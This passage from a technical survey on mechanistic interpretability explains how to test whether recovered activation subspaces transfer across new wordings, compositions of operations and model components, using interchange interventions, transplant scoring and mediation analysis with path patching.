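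Ma and colleagues say that distortion rose by about 12% for the shared code and 24% for the separate codes. Measured against the main table, the rises would be 13% and 25% for Qwen, or 18% and 30% for Llama. By each of these figures, distortion rose less for the shared code, but its description length rose more. Between held-out operations and a left-out family, description length on Qwen rose by 0.095 nats to 1.387 for the shared code and by 0.063 nats to 1.571 for the separate codes. The pattern on Llama is similar, and the shared code stayed shorter throughout.

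They also tested changes of wording. Replacing symbols at random raised distortion to about 0.361 and reduced transfer accuracy to roughly 78%. Without the network's own accuracy on the same prompts, we can't tell how much of that loss comes from the code. Ma and colleagues likewise note that a low score on their Chinese prompts may reflect the model's command of Chinese.

### Using insertions to predict mistakes

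If insertions tend to fail where the network fails, researchers can use them to predict its mistakes. Huang and colleagues do this with a method called counterfactual simulation. They first locate a variable using familiar inputs that the network answers correctly. They then take the variable's values from a run on a new input, insert them into runs on several familiar inputs, and measure how often the output matches the high-level model's prediction.

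Suppose the network answers 14 when a new prompt asks it to double the register, which implies that the register holds 7. The researcher copies the subspace from that run into ten familiar prompts. If the network gives the right answer for a 7 on nine of them, the score is 0.9, and the original answer was probably correct. If the network had reached 14 by a lucky guess, the subspace would probably not hold a 7, and the score would be low. The researcher does not need to know the right answer to the new prompt. However, the score would still be high if the network consistently misread the prompt, for example by storing 8 for a written 7 and then answering 16.

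Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks with two shifts each. They chose shifts that reduce the network's accuracy without changing the correct method of solving the task. In each condition, the network got half the test inputs right and half wrong. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

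The table gives one shift for each task. The confidence column gives the best of the scores calculated from the network's output probabilities. The probe predicts correctness from the activation at the last prompt token.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Network's accuracy | AUC, insertion | AUC, confidence | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two numbers? | Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
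| Which name is not repeated? | Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Which country is a city in? | Template in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Extra option stating "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Obeying an order not to discuss Harry Potter | Rephrased request | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

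Insertion gave the best predictions on eight of the ten shifts. The advantage was small for multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they cover many subjects and the high-level model describes only how the network selects an option.

The price task shows why testing on familiar inputs is not enough. On the original prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and insertion 0.907, so a researcher would have preferred the probe. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while insertion fell only to 0.856. The probe had evidently relied on something that correlated with correct answers in the original prompts but not in the new ones.

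Another experiment varied the size of the shift. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country before the question about a city. With examples from Vietnam, the network's accuracy was 89%, and with examples from Suriname it was 72%. The AUC of one confidence measure fell from 0.903 to 0.693 between these conditions, but the AUC of insertion stayed at about 0.93.

These results are good evidence that the frozen subspaces still carried relevant information on the new inputs. If the subspaces had stopped working, insertions would have failed for right and wrong answers alike, and the AUC would have been near 0.5. However, AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so insertions could succeed less often overall while the right answers still ranked above the wrong ones. These scores are therefore no substitute for measuring IIA on each shift.

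High IIA does not guarantee good predictions either. AUC rose with IIA across subspaces, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes some early variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. A subspace for such a variable can have a perfect IIA but be of little use for predicting where the network will fail.

The choice of base prompts also affects the test. In the price task, the network seemed to answer "no" as soon as a price failed the lower-bound check, without using the upper-bound check. Inserting a new upper-bound result into such a run would have no effect, even if the subspace were correct. A fair test of the upper-bound variable therefore needs base prompts whose prices pass the lower-bound check.

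### Sorting inputs by whether swaps succeed

An average score can hide a claim that holds almost perfectly on some inputs and fails on others. Researchers can guess where the boundary lies and test each side, as with English and code, or they can let the swaps reveal it. Li and colleagues, who traced the middling score for "(A and B) or C" to a particular set of inputs, use the following method:

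1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Swap the representation between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output.
3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, and check whether swaps among those inputs succeed.

The last step is essential because a group chosen for successful swaps will have high IIA by construction. The classifier shows whether the boundary also applies to inputs that were not used to choose the group.

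Li and colleagues applied this to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled a cup. They tested the claim that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement. The model answered over 98% of the prompts correctly, but only 24% of pairs were linked. The successful group was mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the swaps failed for the six in between.

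A classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs on which IIA was 90%. When the classifier used sparse autoencoder features, IIA was 98%. These results are meaningful because the group includes several positions, and swaps between them should change the answer. The researcher can therefore keep the claim for the beginning and end of the list and look for another mechanism in the middle.

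A result from Llama-3.1-8B is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that held the language spoken in a city, and its overall IIA was only 14.3%. After sorting, they found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace preserves a coarse distinction between major languages.

But a subspace with no effect would pass exactly when the two cities shared a language. Sorting would then produce groups with one language each, much like those Li and colleagues found. A simple safeguard is to report IIA separately for swaps that should change the answer.

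Sorting can also improve the high-level model. In the logic task, Li and colleagues started with a single variable for the final answer. Sorting led them to add "A and B" as a variable, and repeating the process revealed A. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". Their classifiers worked on new inputs of the same kind, but a larger shift in the inputs could move the boundary, so the researcher would need to test it again.

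### Editing a board into an impossible position

Some earlier experiments moved the state itself outside the familiar range. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The network received no board as input, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

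They trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, they chose a square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the edit through the remaining layers because later layers could otherwise recover the original state from unedited activations. They then took the network's *N* highest-ranked moves, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

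They did this for 1,000 boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. The average number of errors was 0.12 for the possible boards and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. At least 94% of the possible boards and 97% of the impossible ones therefore had no errors.

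The result on impossible boards is strong evidence that the network applies something like the rules to its internal board, because it could not have learned the legal moves for those boards from its training games. The probe is unlikely to have supplied the rules, since the researchers trained it only to predict what is on each square. They could not make the usual comparison with the network's own accuracy, because no legal game produces these boards, but there were so few errors that little loss of accuracy needs explaining.

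The main weakness is that the edit could have altered more than the chosen square, because it used a nonlinear probe and changed the activations in several layers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed much of this concern. It found that the network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which explains why linear probes for black and white did badly. With labels relative to the player, adding a vector was enough to control the predicted moves.

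*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. This strengthens the case that such models learn the board layout, but not the case that they use it.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A representation can also be sufficient on familiar inputs because those inputs require only part of what the network has learned. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a transformer has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this partly by tracking nesting depth.

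The researchers simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends by keeping only the few directions that captured the most variation in a sample of training sequences. Four of the 32 dimensions were enough for the simplified network to make nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

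The simplified vectors seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but not the finer detail the new patterns required. This resembles a register subspace that works for "is it even" but fails for "double". *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simpler example. With two principal components, a small network could identify an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one. A direction can matter to the computation even if activations vary little along it.

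Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified network matched the original on familiar and new patterns. But on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, it did slightly better than the original, which scored about 75%. A simplified network can therefore match the original under one kind of shift and differ from it under another.

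They found a similar problem in models trained to complete Java code. After they simplified one attention head, a model made the same prediction as before on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. The head appeared to copy words from earlier in the text. Predictions of spaces and common keywords changed less, probably because nearby text is often enough to predict them.

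One response is to adapt the explanation to the new inputs. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders by adjusting the decoder while leaving the encoder and the network unchanged. The adjusted explanation may be more useful, but its success does not show that the original representation was sufficient on the new inputs.

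Refitting is still useful as a comparison. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit (a set of network components) found on one version of a task also explains the network's behaviour on another. It compares the transferred circuit with one found directly on the second version, and resamples the test set to estimate how much the score varies by chance. It treats the versions as using different mechanisms only if transfer fails in both directions.

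The same comparison would help with the register subspace that scored only 41% on code. If a subspace fitted to code prompts scores 94% on new code prompts, the register's value is available at that location in a form that the English subspace misses. If the code subspace also works on English, it is probably the more general representation. If each subspace works only on its own kind of prompt, the network may store the value differently in English and in code, and the researcher should limit the original claim to English.

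## Testing transfer between compositions of operations

A subspace that holds the register's value in both English and code may do so only for the instructions used to find it, so the researcher also has to test whether it transfers to other compositions of operations.

### Three tests on the register

The easiest test uses a single new operation. The researcher finds the subspace with "add 2" and "is it even", freezes it, and then, in a run that doubles 3, replaces the subspace's value with the one from a donor run on 7. The answer should change from 6 to 14, but it will stay at 6 if the model uses this subspace only for the two original instructions.

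A harder test uses a new sequence of familiar operations. The researcher finds the subspace using "add 2" and "double" separately, then inserts the 7 as the starting value for "add 2, then double". The answer should change from 10 to 18. An answer of 9 or 14 would suggest that the network applied only one step to the inserted value.

Even a network that passes this test may never represent the result of the first step. It could calculate 18 directly from 7, as 2 × 7 + 4. In the most demanding test, the researcher therefore edits the value between the two steps. In the base run, the network adds 2 to 3 to get 5, then doubles that to get 10. In the donor run, it doubles 3 to get 6, then adds 2 to get 8. If the researcher replaces the 5 in the base run with the 6 from the donor run, the second step of the base run should give 12.

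| Test | Instructions used to find the subspace | Intervention | Answer without it | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New operation | "add 2", "is it even" | 7 replaces 3 before "double" | 6 | 14 |
| New sequence | "add 2", "double" | 7 replaces 3 before "add 2, then double" | 10 | 18 |
| Edit midway | "add 2", "double" | 6 replaces 5 between "add 2" and "double" | 10 | 12 |

As with new wordings, a failure counts against the subspace only if the network can carry out the same steps on an ordinary prompt.

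Ma and colleagues ran versions of the first two tests. Performance fell least on held-out operations and more on new sequences of two or three steps. A sequence can also be new in how its steps connect. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, such as doubling, from routing, such as whether to double the latest result or the starting value.

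### A held-out sequence must compute something new

A sequence left out of the fitting data may still test nothing new. Adding 2 preserves parity, so "add 2, then is it even" always has the same answer as "is it even", and a subspace that holds only parity will pass. Less obviously, "add 2, then double" computes the same function as "double, add 2, add 2", because both give twice the number plus 4.

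*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) found this problem on a much larger scale. In its experiments, one network receives examples of a rule for transforming small coloured grids and sends a message of eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. A second network receives only the message and a new grid, and has to apply the rule to that grid. Each rule is a sequence of one to three operations from a library of 30, which includes rotations, recolourings and a "gravity" operation that pulls coloured cells to one side.

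Capone held out 212 pairs of operations and 300 triples. Only 6 of the pairs and 100 of the triples computed a transformation that training had not already covered. The rest were duplicates, for several reasons:

- Some operations combine into others. Two quarter turns make a half turn.
- Some can change places. Recolouring a grid and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating it first.
- Some steps do nothing. Once every cell of colour 9 has become colour 3, an instruction to turn colour 9 into colour 1 has no effect, so a trained triple can be equivalent to a held-out pair.
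- Training also rotated, reflected and recoloured the examples at random. A network trained on leftward gravity had therefore also seen upward gravity.

To find the duplicates, Capone compared each held-out rule with every training rule under all eight rotations and reflections and the relevant changes of colour. Two rules counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on 19 specially designed grids and 2,000 random ones, excluding grids where an operation had to break a tie. For the register, the researcher can simply list each sequence's answers for the values 0 to 9 and discard any held-out sequence whose list matches that of a training sequence.

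On the 100 new triples, the second network got the whole grid right 15.8% of the time when the first network was trained only on reward. This rose to 19.1% when the first network was instead trained on the second network's error signal, passed back through the symbols. A channel that sent unrestricted numbers instead of symbols reached 19.2%, so the limited alphabet reduced accuracy only slightly. These scores are low, but copying the input would score zero.

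Capone also tested whether the messages carried the rule. On held-out pairs, giving the second network a message from another episode reduced the share of correct cells from 0.87 to 0.35, or from 0.81 to 0.36 with reward alone. This drop shows that the network used the messages, but it is weak evidence of composition because nearly all of those pairs were duplicates. Capone got better evidence by training new receivers from scratch on the frozen messages. These receivers solved 11–15% of the new triples, compared with 0.4% when the messages were shuffled between episodes.

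### Scoring a transplant

The predicted answer is not enough for a successful transplant, because the inserted code may also overwrite things it should have left alone. Suppose the base has two registers holding 3 and 5, the donor's hold 7 and 8, and the researcher wants to change only the first. Ma and colleagues score three aspects of the result:

- Target correctness is the share of transplants that produce the donor's relation or state. Doubling the first register should give 14.
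- Locality is the share of other listed items that keep their base values. The second register should still hold 5.
- Copy preservation is one minus the rate at which unnecessary donor content appears. The donor's 8 should not turn up in the answer.

The shared code scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85 on these measures, compared with 0.72, 0.75 and 0.66 for separate codes for each operation. The locality score depends on which items the researchers list in advance. If a code holds the contents of both registers, transplanting all of it should change both, and a high locality score would then be a bad sign. The failure rates are also uncertain, because the scores imply that 12% of other items changed and 15% of transplants copied donor content, but these rates are about 4% and 3% in a supplementary figure.

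Ma and colleagues average the three scores into a composite, which they use to compare types of donor.

| Donor | Composite, shared code | Composite, separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| Same task family as the base | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Different task family | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Random, with a code of matching size at the same position | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Random donors score 0.53 on the composite, even though they should not produce the intended change. The composite is this high because two of its three parts are high when the transplant leaves the base unchanged. If the target always differs from the base's own answer, a transplant that did nothing would score 0 for target correctness and 1 for each of the other two parts, for a composite of 0.67. Random donors therefore score lower than no intervention would. They may never have reached the target, since scores of about 0.8 on the other two parts would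 be enough to produce 0.53.

A composite of 0.78 should be judged against 0.67, the score for doing nothing, not against zero. The three scores add up to 2.34 and neither of the other two can exceed 1, so donors from a different family must have reached the target at least 34% of the time. That is real transfer, but it could be much weaker than 0.78 suggests. The separate codes score 0.71 with same-family donors, only just above 0.67. Reporting target correctness separately for each type of donor would remove most of this uncertainty.

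In another test, Ma and colleagues varied the role of the donor's code and the role of the operation that read it, using three roles they call map, compose and reduce. Transplants scored about 0.81–0.88 when the roles matched and mostly 0.00–0.06 when they did not. A transplant that only made the model more confident, or generally disrupted it, would not produce this pattern.

But the same pattern limits the claim that the operations share a code. If a reduce operation could use a value that the model had prepared for a map operation, some of the mismatched scores should be high. They are near zero, which suggests that the code is reusable within a role but not across roles, unless the mismatched tests required information that the donor's code was not supposed to contain.

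### Editing an intermediate result

The midway test requires the network to form an intermediate result in a place the researcher can edit, and it may not. Capone found no evidence that the second network applied the operations one at a time, even though it solved some new triples. A transformer might also do both steps at the last token, in successive layers, so "midway" can mean between two instructions in the text or between two layers at the same token.

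*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tried the edit in a multimodal language model (one that takes images as well as text). In one example, the base's first step gave 2 and its second added 3. The donor's first step gave 12 and its final answer was 11. Inserting the 12 should make the base answer 15, while copying the donor's final answer would give 11. The experiment tested 16 such pairs at eight layers and three token positions in the prompt, and none of the 384 swaps gave the predicted answer.

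This is weak evidence against an intermediate result, because each swap changed only one token and later layers could recompute the original value from the rest of the prompt. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) shows how much the number of replaced positions can matter. It used prompts that teach a task through worked examples, and replaced activations to make the model switch to the donor prompt's task. Replacing the activation at a single position never worked at any of the 28 layers, even though a probe could identify the task perfectly. Replacing the activations at the output tokens of all the examples at layer 8 worked up to 96% of the time, while random activations in those positions had no such effect. However, only 7 of 56 task pairs reached a 50% success rate.

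Before attempting an edit, a researcher can look for signs that the intermediate result exists in the network's activations. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) used word problems in which a girl had *a* stickers, a friend gave her *b* more, and she used *c*. The sum *a* + *b* never appears in the text. A method that finds it in the activations might still be detecting a general tendency to add numbers, so the researchers changed "gave" to "took", which makes the intermediate result *a* − *b*.

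The activations changed in the expected direction. After the researchers removed the effects of the three numbers and the answer's digit, *a* + *b* explained 0.6% of the remaining variance in the "gave" problems and *a* − *b* explained 0.4%. In the "took" problems, they explained 0.1% and 0.8%, and random functions of the numbers explained about 0.1%. The model therefore seems to compute something that depends on the operation, but the signal is very small, and only an intervention could show whether the next step uses it.

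### Months as ordinary numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) successfully edited an intermediate result between layers. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, even though language models represent months as points on one.

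Distributed alignment search was used to find the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result at the last token. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the starting month was close to 100% just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, it was about 80 points lower, while IIA for the result had risen to 100%. The same happened at this layer for weekdays and hours.

They then moved results between tasks. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was similar to the model's accuracy without intervention.

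Feucht and colleagues also swapped in the other direction, inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, such swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and they never produced the name of a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but led to different numbers, so the inserted state held the sum before its conversion to a month. Even when the model had originally answered the month question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the inserted state gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

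This meets the main requirement of the midway test, since the inserted sum goes through the base's own next step. However, the swaps used a combination of two subspaces, one found on addition and one found on the other task, so they do not fully test whether the addition subspace alone would transfer.

A second experiment came closer to that. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on addition, to predict the sum's position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10 and so on. Changing the activations along these probes' directions moved the answers about months, weekdays and hours towards the intended ones. But the change had to be ten times the natural size, so the altered activations may have fallen outside the network's normal distribution.

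The evidence from individual neurons does not depend on such large changes. Only 28 of the MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2%, write strongly to the subspace for sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Almost all the neurons found in the same way for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

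The model does contain the circle of months, but the circle does not appear at the last token until layers 22–25, after the addition. A researcher who had found only the circle could easily have wrongly concluded that the model uses it to do the addition.

### The right structure with the wrong operation

Two tasks can also share a circular structure even though activations from one don't work in the other. Desai and Pendharkar (2026) tested this in *Artificial Unintelligence?* on nine cyclic tasks, including weekdays, months and musical notes. Each question involved moving one or two steps forwards or backwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct qualified on seven tasks. For each of these, they found a circular arrangement that also appeared with new prompt templates, and a small set of MLP neurons that could account for most of one layer's contribution to the task.

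These sets had little in common. The median overlap was 0.122, on a scale where 1 means that two sets are identical. To see whether one task's neurons could still help with another, Desai and Pendharkar did the following:

1. Run a question from the target task, such as the day after Tuesday, and record how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the best wrong one.
2. Set the source task's neurons to zero and record this margin again.
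3. Fill those neurons with activations from a source question that starts at a similar point in its own cycle, and record the margin a third time.

restoration = (margin after filling − margin after zeroing) ÷ (original margin − margin after zeroing)

For example, if the three margins are 4, 1 and 3, the donor restores two-thirds of the loss. Across 42 ordered pairs of tasks, donors that moved by the same number of steps in the same direction restored 0.651 more than donors that moved differently (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). Both kinds of donor came from the same circular task, so the circle alone did not determine whether the transplant worked. A finer measure of how similarly the two tasks' neurons moved around their circles was almost uncorrelated with the strength of transfer (correlation 0.031).

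Desai and Pendharkar conclude that researchers should test the stored state and the operation separately, but their comparison does not fully separate them. If two donors start at the same point and move differently, they also finish at different points, so the mismatched donor may have carried the wrong answer rather than the wrong operation.

One of their controls could help show whether the activations carried the movement or the position. It used donors that made the right movement but started half a cycle away, so they had the right operation and the wrong answer. They report its score only as part of an average over three controls. The matched donor beat that average by 0.252 and the mismatched donor by 0.651, so it beat the other two controls, the half-cycle donors and random neurons, by only about 0.05 on average. If the half-cycle donors did almost as well as the matched ones, the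 activations probably carried the movement and not the position, but confirming that they did requires a separate score for the half-cycle control.

In the earlier register swap, the base doubled 3 and the donor added 2 to 7. An answer of 14 meant that only the donor's value had moved, because the network doubled 7. An answer of 5 would mean that only the donor's instruction had moved, because the network would have added 2 to 3. If swapping one subspace gives 14 and swapping another gives 5, the network probably stores the value and the instruction separately.

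### Moving an operation without its state

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tried to transfer only the operation. For the number 3, Shan subtracted the activation for "next" from the activation for "previous". Adding this difference to a run in which the model must give the letter after *i* should change the answer from *j* to *h*. The number 3 and the letter *i* are at different places in their sequences, so copying the position from the number run would not give *h*.

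Shan compared each difference with 32 random directions of the same size and with the difference for a wrong operation. There were 36 combinations of wording, type of sequence and change of operation, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did the underlying tasks reliably enough for only 12 to qualify in the first round and only six in the second. Five of the 12 passed, as did three of the six, and one combination passed in both rounds. Passing meant that the intervention made the new answer more likely relative to the old one, but the model did not necessarily give the new answer.

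Without controls like these, a general disturbance can look like a transferred operation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that disabling five attention heads damaged Qwen's performance when it added or subtracted clock times. Restoring the most important head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke moved the heads' activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209.

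That result is weak evidence of transfer because, in a control, activations from a donor prompt with the same operation as the base prompt raised the log-probability by 1.338. The heads therefore carried general information about the donor prompt rather than information specific to addition. Quirke also tried to change the inner operation in expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*. A direction in the activations clearly distinguished plus from minus, but adding it did not make Qwen give the other operation's answer.

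### Function vectors across prompt templates

Quirke's method did detect operations that were easier to move, recovering known function vectors when Quirke inserted them into prompts that left the task unclear. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, calculated each one by taking the model's average activation on prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracting its average on bare prompts. Adding the vector to a bare prompt should have about the same effect as supplying the examples.

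To test whether these vectors depend on wording, Nadaf used eight prompt templates for each of 12 tasks. "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =" are two templates for the same task. Across all tasks and six models, this gave 4,032 pairs of a source template and a different target template. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Accuracy, same template | Accuracy, different template |
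|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Plurals | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Capital cities | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Past tenses | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |

Most vectors lost little accuracy on new templates. Nadaf reports the best result over many layers and strengths, which inflates the scores somewhat, but this affects both columns.

The vectors seem to change what the model computes in later layers rather than promote particular answers directly. On average, at most 3.5% of the 50 tokens that a vector most directly favours were correct outputs for the task. In Llama, a vector for capital cities could reach an accuracy of 0.88, but when Nadaf converted the steered activations in intermediate layers directly into word predictions, the correct capital was rarely among the top ten.

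Similarity between vectors poorly predicted whether they would transfer. After controlling for the task a vector came from, Nadaf found that its cosine similarity to the target template's vector explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. Like the result on cyclic tasks, this is a good reason to test transfer by intervention instead of inferring it from geometry.

However, changing the template is a fairly mild test of composition. Every template names its task, so the vector for opposites only has to strengthen a request already in the prompt. Steering also worked best on tasks the models could do without it. A harder test would add the vector for opposites to a prompt that asks for a plural, or use it as one step in a longer sequence.

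### Edits that must survive repeated steps

A world model predicts how a scene will change by applying the same update repeatedly, so it provides a long sequence of operations. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained small networks to predict two discs moving and colliding in a box. Each network represented the scene as a state of 192 numbers. Liu and Chen wanted to change one component of a disc's velocity with a single edit, then let the network predict the next 12 steps without further help.

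They compared 1,024 pairs of states with and without such a change and found the main directions along which they differed. They then used a linear map to calculate how far to move in each direction, given the current scene and the desired change. One or two directions were not enough, and four was the smallest number they tested that worked.

With this number fixed, they repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks. In scenes without collisions, the predicted path met all the criteria in 87%, 100% and 71% of cases. In scenes with collisions, the figures were 91%, 92% and 97%. The third network missed the required success rate in scenes without collisions, but they had decided in advance that two out of three networks would be enough. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks.

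Liu and Chen had fitted the map only to changes in one component of velocity, but the same directions could also change both components of a disc's velocity at once. These double edits succeeded in 90% of cases in networks that had not seen such double changes in training, and in 98% in networks that had. Showing the networks the altered scene directly succeeded in 97% and 99% of cases respectively, so the edits worked almost as well.

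By contrast, the success rate for changes of position provided no evidence that the edit had moved the disc. The edited networks predicted the new paths well enough to pass, but so did networks with a random edit or no edit at all.

Editing the four directions worked well for changing the velocity, but the network did not keep the velocity there. Liu and Chen estimated that after one update, only about 2–3% of a successful edit's strength remained within those directions, while the rest had spread through the other dimensions.

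The same could be true of the register. After "add 2", the network might hold the new value outside the subspace that held the original one and still double it correctly. If a midway edit fails in the original subspace, the researcher should search for a new subspace after the first step, using some sequences to find it and others to test it. A successful edit in the new subspace would show that the next step can use the intermediate result, but not that the network stores it in the same form as the starting value.

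## Testing whether the representation carries information between components

To test mediation, researchers change the component that produces a value and measure how much of the effect on a later component disappears when they block the representation from passing the change on.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the register task, the producer might be an attention head in layer 10 that writes the register's number into the residual stream. The representation is the recovered subspace after layer 12, and the consumer is a head in layer 20 that fetches the number when the instruction is "double". The base prompt sets the register to 3 and the donor prompt sets it to 7. To change the producer, the researcher replaces its output in the base run with its output from the donor run. The effect is the change in how strongly the consumer's output favours 14 over 6, measured in logits.

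Mediation analysis, which interpretability researchers borrowed from statistics, separates three effects:

- The total effect is the change in the consumer when the producer changes and everything between them responds.
- The direct effect is the change that remains when the representation stays at its base value. It is "direct" only in the sense that it avoids the representation, and it may still pass through many other components.
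- The indirect effect is the change when the producer stays at its base value and only the representation takes the value that the changed producer would have given it.

The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network on the base prompt and save the representation.
2. Change the producer, let the later layers respond, and measure the effect on the consumer. Suppose it is 4.0. Save the representation's new value.
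3. Change the producer again, but hold the representation at its base value on the route to the consumer. Suppose the effect is now 1.0.
4. Restore the representation's new value. The effect should return to 4.0.
5. Return the producer to its base output, insert only the representation's new value, and measure the effect again.

The mediated fraction is the share of the effect that blocking removes:

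mediated fraction = (total effect − effect with the route blocked) ÷ total effect = (4.0 − 1.0) ÷ 4.0 = 0.75

Step 4 mainly checks for programming errors, because undoing the block exactly recreates the run in step 2. Step 5 is more informative because it inserts the representation alone. Suppose the producer *p* and the representation *r* are both 0 in the base run and 1 after the change. If the consumer's output is *p* + 3*r*, inserting the representation alone gives 3.0, the same amount that blocking removed. If the output is *p* + *r* + 2*pr*, the total effect is still 4.0 and blocking still leaves 1.0, but inserting the representation alone gives only 1.0. The mediated fraction is 0.75 in both cases, but in the second case most of that share also depends on something the producer sends by another route.

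### Changing one route and leaving the others

Step 3 has to change what one consumer receives without changing what the rest of the network receives. Path patching does this by editing the consumer's input instead of the shared stream. Let *h* be the stream that the consumer reads in the base run, *h*′ the stream after the producer has changed, and *P* the projection onto the subspace. The consumer receives

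*h*′ + *P*(*h* − *h*′)

This vector has the base value inside the subspace and the changed value everywhere else. All other components still read *h*′.

The same method works for whole components. Since the stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract the producer's base-run output from the consumer's input, add the producer's donor-run output, and leave everything else as it was in the base run. This isolates the direct path from the producer to the consumer.

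A route can also lead to just one of an attention head's three inputs. The head compares the current token's query with each available token's key to determine where to attend, then copies information, called values, from the tokens it attends to. A producer can therefore change where the head attends by changing the queries or keys, or change what it copies by changing the values.

The result depends on where the researcher blocks the representation. Suppose an MLP in layer 15 reads the register subspace and rewrites the number along other directions. If the researcher holds the subspace at its base value only at the consumer's input, the number still reaches the consumer through this MLP, and the mediated fraction is low. Holding the subspace at its base value for every component after layer 12 also blocks the route through the MLP, but it changes what other consumers receive. The researcher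 should therefore specify which routes the claim includes. Both interventions combine parts of two runs, so either can also activate a hidden pathway.

### Why the fractions need not add up to 1

Suppose two routes together carry the whole of a producer's effect, which is again 4.0. If either route alone can produce the full effect, blocking one leaves the effect at 4.0. Each route therefore has a mediated fraction of 0, although together they carry all of it. If the consumer needs both routes, blocking either one removes the whole effect, so each has a mediated fraction of 1.

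| Arrangement | Route 1 blocked | Route 2 blocked | Both blocked | Share produced by inserting route 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add (3.0 and 1.0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Either route is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both routes are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Blocking both routes together reveals the redundancy. If the joint fraction is larger than the sum of the separate fractions, the routes can replace each other at least in part, and if it is smaller, they depend on each other. Inserting one route alone also distinguishes these arrangements.

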